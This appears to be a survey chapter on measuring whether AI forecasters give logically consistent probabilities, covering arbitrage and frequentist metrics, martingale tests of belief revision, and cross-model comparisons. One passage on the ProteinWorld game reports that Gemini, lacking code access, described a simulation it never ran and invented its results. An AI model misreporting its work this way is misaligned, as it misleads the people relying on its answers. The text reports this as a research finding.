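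A language model therefore rates each combination of questions from 0 to 10 for relevance, based on whether anyone might have a reason to ask it. The model's instructions include a relevant example, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and strong economic growth in 2025, which are related because a president may affect the economy. They also include an irrelevant one, Trump winning and somebody breaking the men's deadlift record. Paleka and colleagues rated 2,000 combinations and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Choosing related events also makes the conditional checks harder to pass, because a forecaster could ignore the condition and still be right if the events were unrelated.

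A combined question needs careful wording because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one. The instructions therefore tell GPT-4o to ask whether either of the following will occur and then list the two events. The new question must also contain every detail of both sets of resolution criteria, because the forecaster will see it without the originals. Paleka and colleagues decided against the easier option of printing the two original questions and naming the logical operation that joins them, because forecasters might behave differently with such an unnatural format.

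Another call to the model then verifies each tuple and rejects it if the questions lack the intended relation. Invalid pairs can be easy to miss. Under the instructions for Consequence, for example, the verifier should reject a pair that first asks whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia in 2050, then whether Asia will have at least 3 billion people. A yes to the first guarantees a yes to the second only if the world population is at least 6 billion, which the first question doesn't specify. The verifier should also reject a second question that just describes an epidemic more vaguely than the first. It should accept one that lowers the threshold for an epidemic from 15 infections per 100,000 people to 10, because any epidemic that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

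### Why each question gets its own session

The forecaster answers each question in a tuple without seeing the others or its earlier answers. If it saw an event and its negation together, it could get the second probability by subtracting the first from 100%, and the check would test little more than arithmetic.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, justify separate queries as closer to real use, since people ask a model related questions in sessions that share no context. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, took questions from ForecastBench, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes, and asked groups of related ones both separately and in a single chat. They treat the single chat as the weaker test because it shows only that the model can stay consistent within one context.

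Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 tuples, 500 for each check. Some forecasters gave only a probability, while others reasoned in writing first, and a second, smaller model extracted the probability from their text. Paleka and colleagues then turned each tuple of forecasts into a score.

### What a trader could win

Andrews's definition of the best Dutch book caps the stakes to keep the trader's profit finite. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move against the trader. They treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, a dealer that follows a pricing rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson.

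Under this rule, a trader who moves a question's price from p₀ to p receives log p − log p₀ dollars if the question resolves Yes, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it resolves No. The logarithms are natural, and a negative amount is a loss. For example, lowering a price from 0.6 to 0.5 earns 22 cents if the answer is No and loses 18 cents if it is Yes. These payments are differences between logarithmic scores, so the trader profits by giving a better forecast than the existing price.

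The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee across a whole tuple, whichever logically possible outcome occurs. It is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

For Negation, the metric has an exact formula. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the first question resolves Yes and the second No, so the total profit is

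log p − log a + log p − log(1 − b) = 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)].

If the event doesn't happen, the profit is

log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) + log(1 − p) − log b = 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b].

Raising p increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the second. The trader's worst result is therefore best when the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

p = √[a(1 − b)] / S, where S = √[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b].

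Substituting this p into either line gives a guaranteed profit of −2 log S. When a and b add up to 1, S is 1 and the profit is zero. Otherwise S is below 1 and the profit is positive.

If a forecaster gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, S is √0.2 + √0.3, or about 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues fail any tuple with a profit of 0.01 or more. They describe this threshold as equivalent to giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

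Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give an S of √0.24 + √0.24, or about 0.980, and a profit of about 0.04. The corrected price is 0.5 for both questions. Whichever way the event turns out, the trader gains 22 cents on one question and loses 18 cents on the other, for a net profit of 4 cents. The sum of the forecasts is twice as far from 1 as with 0.5 and 0.6, but the profit is four times as large. Near 50%, the profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small discrepancies yield very little profit. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001.

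The formula also distinguishes the two cases that the earlier score treated alike. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of about 0.057, more than five times the profit from 0.5 and 0.6. The metric penalizes inconsistency more near 0 and 1 because the logarithm changes fastest there. A forecaster that gave 100% to both an event and its negation would have an S of zero and an unlimited loss, so a few answers like this can dominate an average.

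For Paraphrase, the formula is the same with 1 − b in place of b. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same event give the trader a sure profit of about 0.095 at a corrected price of 0.555. The log-odds of that price p, log[p/(1 − p)], are the average of the two forecasts' log-odds.

The Cond check has three possible outcomes: the party wins and raises the tax, it wins and doesn't raise the tax, or it loses. If it loses, the conditional question about the tax is void, and Paleka and colleagues count the trader's profit on that question as zero. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.4 to a win, 0.5 to a tax rise given a win, and 0.3 to both happening, when it should give 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to both. The trader can move the three prices to about 0.43, 0.57 and 0.25 and make about 0.013 in all three outcomes, so the tuple fails.

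Most of the other checks have no simple formula. For these, a program moves all the prices in small steps so that the trader's profit grows equally in every possible outcome, and stops when the forecasts become consistent. The score is still an amount of money, so scores from different checks can be added or averaged. The corrected prices can also be used to repair inconsistent forecasts (discussed in a later section).

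*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses different formulas for different checks instead of this common unit. It scores an event and its negation by the squared distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1. This is simple to build into a training objective, but it gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 the same score as 0.89 and 0.01, the fault that Paleka and colleagues set out to remove. It scores nested events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%, with another formula, and in training Yuan and colleagues choose how heavily to weight each kind of violation.

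### Allowing for noise

Under de Finetti's theorem, a set of probabilities is either coherent or not. A model that simulates an election might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next and still be useful. Language models also vary between runs. Almost every forecaster would fail a strict test, so a graded score is needed to distinguish a slightly unsteady forecaster from one that contradicts itself badly.

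Paleka and colleagues offer a second graded score, the frequentist metric, which comes from statistical testing. It starts from an ideal forecaster that has a perfect simulator of the world. The forecaster runs it n times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event occurs. With separate runs for an event and its negation, the two forecasts would seldom add up to exactly 1. A forecast for an event with a true probability of p would typically be off by √[p(1 − p)/n], its standard deviation. The metric compares the actual gap with the gap that such sampling would produce. For Negation, it is

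|a + b − 1| / √[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001].

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400 and rejected gaps of more than 2.58 standard deviations, a limit the ideal forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. These choices give a threshold of 0.129. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail, so the two metrics have nearly the same cutoff.

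| Forecasts for an event and its negation | Distance of their sum from 1 | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The frequentist metric grows in proportion to the gap, while the arbitrage metric grows roughly with its square. An average of arbitrage scores therefore depends more on a forecaster's few worst tuples than an average of frequentist scores does, so two forecasters may rank differently under the two metrics.

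The choice of 400 runs is a convention that sets how strict the test is, not an estimate of how much any real forecaster varies. Paleka and colleagues left that measurement to later work. A forecaster that gives very different answers each time will fail many checks under either metric, and the score alone can't show whether it holds contradictory views or its answers just vary between runs.

To reduce random variation in the answers, Fluri and colleagues asked each question several times and took the median. To measure the remaining noise, they also asked the identical question four times and scored the answers as if they were responses to paraphrases. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

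Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, goes further and measures each model's own noise. The test resembles ExpEvidence. A model reads some records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine, and directly estimates the probability of an event. In separate calls, it estimates the probability of each possible cause and of the event given each cause. Potash combines these into a second probability for the event and measures the gap between the two event probabilities in log-odds.

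For some items, Potash asks every question in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". A gap of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1 across the three averages to zero and looks like noise, while a gap of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35 persists across wordings. Potash estimates the noise from the spread between wordings and subtracts its expected contribution, which leaves the persistent part.

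GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but after the correction, GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, which is statistically compatible with zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging several answers should therefore make GLM's forecasts more consistent, but Gemini's would stay inconsistent however many were averaged.

### When the questions do not quite match

All these scores assume that the questions are related in the way the check requires. If they aren't, a good forecaster can fail the check by answering correctly.

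Even negation, which looks like the easiest relation to get right, can go wrong if the two questions leave out a possible outcome. Fluri and colleagues asked whether more than half of the United States Senate would be women in 2035, and paired this with a question about whether half or less would be. If the second question had been about fewer than half, neither question would have covered a Senate with exactly 50 women out of 100.

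Resolution criteria leave subtler gaps between a question and its negation. Paleka and colleagues print a machine-written question about a Russian Moon landing that resolves No if the evidence is ambiguous and no official body settles the matter. A negation with the same rule would also resolve No in that case, so the two probabilities should add up to less than 100%. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of clearly happening, a 60% chance of clearly not happening and a 10% chance of ending in ambiguity. A forecaster that read both questions carefully would answer 0.3 and 0.6, which would give the trader an apparent profit of 0.011, and the tuple would fail. A forecaster that read only the titles might answer 0.3 and 0.7 and pass.

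Dates cause similar problems. In another printed example, from Metaculus, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A paraphrase based on the title would exclude landings during 2030, even though they would resolve the original question Yes. For combined questions, a program sets the resolution date to the latest of the originals' dates, so an event with an earlier deadline gets extra time if the text doesn't repeat that deadline.

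Paraphrases can also differ in the source that settles them. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events across ten prediction-market venues. Kalshi and Polymarket both asked about the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi used the Central Park weather station and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. A forecaster could correctly give 30% to a temperature record at one station and 40% at the other, and a Paraphrase check would mark the forecasts as inconsistent. Gebele and Matthes found that markets also differ in their cutoff times and their rules for cancelling questions or handling disputes. They use a separate relation for pairs where a Yes on one question guarantees a Yes on the other, but not the reverse. Such pairs belong under Consequence.

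A conditional question needs a clear rule for what happens when its condition fails. In the earlier example, the party has a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.5 chance of raising the tax if it wins. If the tax question becomes void when the party loses, the right forecast is 0.5. If it resolves No instead, the right forecast is 0.2, the probability that the party wins and raises the tax. The Cond check would then multiply 0.4 by 0.2 to get 0.08, compare that with the forecast of 0.2 for both events, and report a profit of about 0.03. This is three times the pass threshold, even though all the forecasts are correct.

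Yuan and colleagues measured how often such errors get past verification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write related versions of ForecastBench questions and used a language model as a judge. The judge rejected only one of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 partitions. Partitions are harder to write because exactly one question in each set must resolve Yes, so the questions have to cover every outcome without overlap. The researchers then checked 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no errors.

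The audit found no errors in 50 groups, but it can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6% among the approved groups. If 5.82% of them were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors 5% of the time. An error rate that high hardly matters when a forecaster fails half of its checks, but if a future forecaster fails only 3%, faulty questions could account for all of its apparent mistakes. Fluri and colleagues expected that as models improve, people or trustworthy models would have to examine violations before anyone treats them as errors.

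Andrews and Sarkar build every question from a known list of possibilities, as Andrews proposed, so they need no verifier. They ask for the probability that a stock's return on the next trading day will fall into one of four ranges, or into any combination of them, for a total of 14 events. A linear program then finds the best Dutch book against all 14 forecasts at once. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 by betting a third of a unit on each question. However, questions this uniform can't test whether a forecaster recognises the same political event in two different descriptions.

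## Can a forecaster's changes of mind be checked?

The checks so far compare forecasts that a system makes at the same time. Forecasters also revise their answers as news arrives, and a revision can be wrong even if each day's forecasts are coherent. Judging a single revision usually requires knowing how much the news should matter, which is what people ask a forecaster. But probability theory limits how forecasts can change on average, whatever the news is.

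### Why nobody should be able to predict a revision

Today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 0.30 chance of falling this year, and parliament votes on the budget tomorrow. If the vote goes badly, which has a 0.4 chance of happening, the forecast will rise to 0.60. Otherwise it will drop to 0.10. The average is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30, so the forecaster passes the check.

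If the forecast would drop only to 0.20 after a good vote, the average would be 0.36. The forecaster should then forecast 0.36 today, because it already has the information needed to calculate that average. If it forecasts 0.30 instead, a trader could buy a share from it for 30 cents today and sell it back tomorrow for an average of 36 cents. The ExpEvidence check applies the same arithmetic to conditional forecasts made at one time.

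The rule allows a forecast to be more likely to fall than to rise. In the example, it falls 60% of the time, but the rises are larger. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election in three weeks unless he makes a gaffe. If he has an even chance of making one each week, the right forecast of his winning starts at 12.5% and rises to 25%, 50% and 100% as each week passes without one. Researchers who looked only at winners would see forecasts that always rose and would wrongly find drift in a perfect forecaster's predictions, so they have to include the questions that resolved No.

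### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin derive a test from the martingale property. They measure a forecast's movement by its squared change and its uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty. In the budget example, uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

| Tomorrow's forecast | Probability | Squared movement | Uncertainty tomorrow | Fall in uncertainty |
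|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A bad vote leaves the forecaster less certain than before, but the average fall is still 0.06, the same as the average squared movement. For any change from p to q, the difference between the two quantities is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Today's forecast p is fixed, and the average of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

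The formula also shows which errors the test can find. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty if forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, and is smaller than that fall if they tend to drift away from 50%. When p is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero for every q, so a forecaster that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass the test even though it breaks the martingale rule.

A forecaster that overreacts to news drifts towards 50% on average. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and a signal about it is right 80% of the time. A correct forecaster moves to 50% after a positive signal and to about 6% after a negative one. A forecaster that counts the signal twice moves to 80% or about 1.5%. The positive signal arrives 32% of the time, so the second forecaster's average forecast rises from 20% to about 27%. Its expected movement is 0.138, but its uncertainty is expected to fall by only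 0.098.

Uncertainty falls to zero once the outcome is known. The expected total movement from the first forecast, p, to the outcome is therefore p(1 − p), however many revisions there are. For a first forecast of 0.30, this is 0.21.

### People, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Across 593,218 forecasts, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Excess movement was also a stable trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, its correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Augenblick and Rabin consider it implausible that random reporting errors produced the excess, because the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%.

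An algorithm from the baseball website Fangraphs estimates a team's chance of winning after each play from the results of similar situations in earlier seasons. It had the opposite fault: over 11,753 games, its forecasts moved about 7% less than they should have. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the past results may have been out of date. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time but now always win, the algorithm's forecast will start at 90% and predictably rise to 100%.

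Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to the rule. Across 286,257 sporting events, they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. But an average can hide errors that cancel out, and Augenblick and Rabin report that the market overreacted early in events and underreacted later. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) also found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both faults could move by nearly the right amount overall, so it helps to test its reactions to weak and strong evidence separately.

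### Drift while a model reasons

Language models can change their answers without any news, just by reasoning longer. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's starting view predicts the direction of these changes. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1.

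The Martingale Score is the slope of a regression line that predicts the change in belief from the earlier belief. It should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. At 0.037, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.03 at each step relative to one that starts at 0.1, and this can add up over many steps. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average slope across all topics only from 0.075 to 0.072. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

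Random errors by the judge, GPT-4o, can't explain the positive slopes, but a systematic error could, for example if it scored longer arguments as more confident. When a random error makes the score for an early belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. Two people's scores mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they covered only 20 and 18 problems.

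He and colleagues call the pattern belief entrenchment and compare it to confirmation bias. But a model whose first answers are too cautious would also have a positive slope. If it starts at 60% when 80% would be right, moving further in the same direction improves the forecast. The evidence that the drift is harmful is that Brier scores were worse in forecasting set-ups with slopes further from zero. Step-by-step forecasts with a slope near zero scored slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, while those with a slope of 0.04 scored worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, so some other weakness could have caused both the drift and the poor forecasts.

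### Drift when a model repeats itself

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a judge by using multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question many times in one long list, such as C, A, C, C, with each letter drawn at random from the model's probabilities for the options. Before each draw, they recorded the exact probability of every option. The model's input included its earlier letters, but these came from the model itself and added no information about the world. Averaged over many lists, the probabilities for the tenth letter should therefore match those for the first.

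On a question from the benchmark CommonsenseQA, the average probabilities of the small model Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to the warm-up period of a simulation. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, because drifts in opposite directions on different lists could cancel out in the average.

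They reduced the drift in two ways. First, they asked the question several times in the ordinary way and pasted the answers into the prompt as the start of the list. These seed answers give the model a rough summary of its own uncertainty. Second, they trained the model with a self-consistency loss, a penalty for any gap between its probabilities early in the list and those a few answers later. The training moves the earlier probabilities towards the later ones. Both methods reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and in another small model, OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best.

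The effect on answer quality was mixed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| List with five seed answers | 78% | 0.197 |
| Trained model with five seed answers | 77% | 0.067 |
| Asked once in the ordinary way | 78% | 0.107 |

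Seed answers restored the accuracy the model lost by writing a list but worsened its calibration. The trained model was better calibrated than the original on this benchmark, but on another, TinyMMLU, OLMo's calibration error rose from 0.094 without seeds to 0.140 after training and one seed answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true, since it trains the model to match its own later answer.

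### One conversation or many

A forecaster that updates daily may start a new session each time or continue an old one, and the choice greatly affects its consistency. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 groups of related questions. Ten groups paired an event with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same question, and ten raised a threshold in six steps. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the groups contained a violation for almost every combination of model and check. For example, Gemini gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

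When the models could see their previous answers in a single conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared set of beliefs to draw on across conversations. However, the researchers count even a one-percentage-point gap as a violation, and they set the models to answer with some randomness, so part of the difference may be noise.

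A forecaster's revisions are hard to test. If each forecast comes from a fresh session, yesterday's 30% and today's 38% may differ even though nothing happened in between. If the forecaster sees yesterday's answer, it may stay close to that number to look consistent.

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating directly with their game ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. The model receives the starting probabilities and the statistics of every protein, so Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities after each result. In one case, the correct probabilities were 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to respond immediately, but got the exact figures when it could reason first.

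A harder version needs a computer simulation, and reasoning wasn't enough to solve it. When Gemini couldn't run code, it described a simulation it had not run and made up the results. In one case it gave a protein a probability of 85%, when the correct probability was 26%. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions and compared each update with what Bayes' rule implied from the model's own judgments about which animals fit which answers. With reasoning on, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. These results suggest that modern models can update well when the meaning of the evidence is clear. It is less clear in forecasting, where, for example, nobody supplies the probability that a government about to fall would lose a budget vote.

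### How much a record of revisions can prove

Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster whose probability of a Republican win goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her total movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.21, yet she ends slightly less certain than she began. These changes suggest overreaction, though a good forecaster who received surprising news would sometimes make the same ones. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.065. Swinging between 25% and 75% about eight times would produce that much movement.

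Too little movement is even harder to detect in one record. Suppose the gaffe-prone politician has a 50% chance of surviving a campaign of several hundred days. If he survives, the right forecast rises to 100% in tiny steps, and its total movement is close to zero. Without other records, we can't tell whether a smooth climb like this is a mistake.

Pooling questions helps, but it takes a lot of them. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster that gave new evidence 1.2 times its proper weight failed the test 10% of the time with 10 questions and 62% of the time with 100. A correct forecaster would fail about 5% of the time.

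Random variation is a particular problem with language models. If each forecast contains an independent random error with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to the expected excess movement. An error with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds only 0.005 per revision. Over 42 daily revisions, that adds up to 0.21, which equals the total movement expected of a forecast that starts at 0.30, so a forecaster that responded perfectly to the news would appear to move twice as much as it should.

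A tester can estimate this noise by repeating each question on the same day with the same news articles, and then subtract it, much as Potash did. Averaging ten independent answers before running the test cuts the added movement by nine-tenths. Whether to remove the noise depends on how people use the system. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random swings may themselves be a fault, and somebody who asks only once gets the noise along with the forecast.

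A forecaster that never updates passes the martingale test because its average change is zero. It may also pass once the outcomes are known. Suppose it gives each event in a set a fixed 30% chance, and 30% of them happen. The final jumps to 0 or 1 then have an average squared size of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which equals its initial uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7. It fails only if its fixed forecast is wrong on average. If half of the events happened, for instance, the average squared jump would be 0.29.

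A forecaster can therefore ignore news and still satisfy the rule, but it breaks the rule if it forgets earlier news. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster that bases each forecast only on the latest piece of evidence. It can be perfectly calibrated, yet its forecasts keep moving without becoming more certain, so it fails the movement test. To catch a forecaster that ignores news, a tester needs evidence whose meaning is already clear, as in ProteinWorld, or enough outcomes to show that a better-informed forecaster gets better Brier scores.

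## How consistent are AI forecasters, and are the consistent ones more accurate?

Early AI forecasters often contradicted themselves badly. Fluri and colleagues checked whether a model's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of 175 question pairs, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. GPT-4 also had fewer strong violations on paraphrases (12.5% against 30.8%) and on quantities that can move in only one direction (16% against 42%). The Bayes' rule check has a stricter threshold, and GPT-4 still failed it 58.8% of the time, against 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With only 51 sets of questions, that ten-point difference could easily be chance.

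Paleka and colleagues later tested o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on their ten checks. It failed Negation on 58% of the tuples built from forecasting platforms and 52% of those built from news articles. Its average loss on Negation was 0.07 to 0.08, roughly the loss of a forecaster who answers 63% to both an event and its negation. The model did better on checks that accept a range of answers, failing And on about a quarter of tuples and Consequence on 18 to 27%, compared with 57 to 65% for AndOr and But.

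These figures don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the two teams used different questions and thresholds. On Negation, Fluri and colleagues tolerated a gap of 20 points, while Paleka and colleagues fail a pair near 50% once the gap reaches ten. Results from 2026 are no easier to compare. Filbry and colleagues found violation rates above 50% across separate conversations, but they counted gaps as small as one point. Yuan and colleagues report squared errors instead, which imply that a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100%. Later models clearly still contradict themselves, but a fair comparison between models needs the same test for all of them.

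### Fifteen models on one scale

Andrews and Sarkar ran such a test on 15 models with their stock-market questions. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models were shown the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about 14 overlapping events on the next trading day. A trader could make a sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked by betting against the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 against those of Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. This profit equals the largest change that any single forecast needs for the whole set to become coherent. In an average case, at least one of Mistral's 14 forecasts would have had to move by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

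GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from August 2025, and the other 14 models included much newer and more capable ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily make more coherent forecasts, at least on questions like these.

GPT-OSS-120B's remaining incoherence was mostly not random. The model gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so averaging the passes helped only a little. Changes to the prompt had far larger effects. Incoherence rose most, up to tenfold, when the person asking added a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt optimistic. It also rose after remarks about a phone battery at 70% or a cup of coffee that morning. A news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, even though it was useful information.

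The model was also less consistent on distant questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the sure profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure. Those prompts were longer and more complicated, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the result suggests that a consistency score from short-term questions may not hold for long-term ones, where such scores are most needed.

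Because wording matters so much, a contradiction between two answers may come from how a model turns what it has learned into a number. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes instead of stated answers. They trained these small classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate how far 12 models treated statements such as "Oslo is in Norway" as true, both alone and given another statement. The median adjustment needed to make these probabilities coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. That is fairly small, but the statements concerned settled matters such as where cities are and what words mean. It is unclear whether a model's internal probabilities for next year's elections would be as coherent.

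### Reasoning through a hidden cause

The most detailed recent measurements come from Potash. The work responds to Scientist AI, the research organisation LawZero's project to build a predictor that doesn't act in the world. This predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence, and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities for those explanations. Potash tested whether ordinary models, without that training, already give the same answer both ways.

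One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Two news sources report that the plant will stay open and one reports that it will close. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct, and the model has to judge which from the source's past record. One call asks for the probability that the plant will close. Separate calls ask for the probability that one of the sources, the *Gazette*, is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers combine like this:

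0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model's direct answer should equal the answer calculated from its own numbers, even if those numbers are wrong. Potash calls the difference the residual and measures it in log-odds, where a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

Other items involve machine faults, tables of counts, and chains of claims about invented people and companies. Some items give every probability as a number, while others use only words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 95 items.

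As described earlier, Potash uses three wordings of the same question to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. If the random error in a residual has variance σ², an average over three wordings still contains a third of it, so Potash subtracts that much:

persistent residual = √(mean squared three-wording average − σ²/3).

GLM 5.3 had a σ of 0.53, so noise alone would make its averages over three wordings about 0.31 in size. Their actual size is about 0.33, which leaves a persistent residual of only 0.11.

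| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Same gap in percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
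| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The difference in coherence between the first two models isn't statistically significant, but both are clearly more coherent than the last three. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the former is a root mean square, which weights large gaps more heavily. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items but had large gaps on a few, whichever wording Potash used.

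The gaps were close to zero on the machine and news-source items that stated every number, where no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Six of the seven models also stayed at 0.11 or below when Potash described machine faults only in words. The gaps were large when the evidence was verbal and the question also depended on a chain of linked claims, with mean residuals of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Real forecasting questions usually have both features, so the small averages at the top of the table may understate how inconsistent the models are on them.

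Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its combined ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. But most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item, so adding or subtracting a constant would not remove it.

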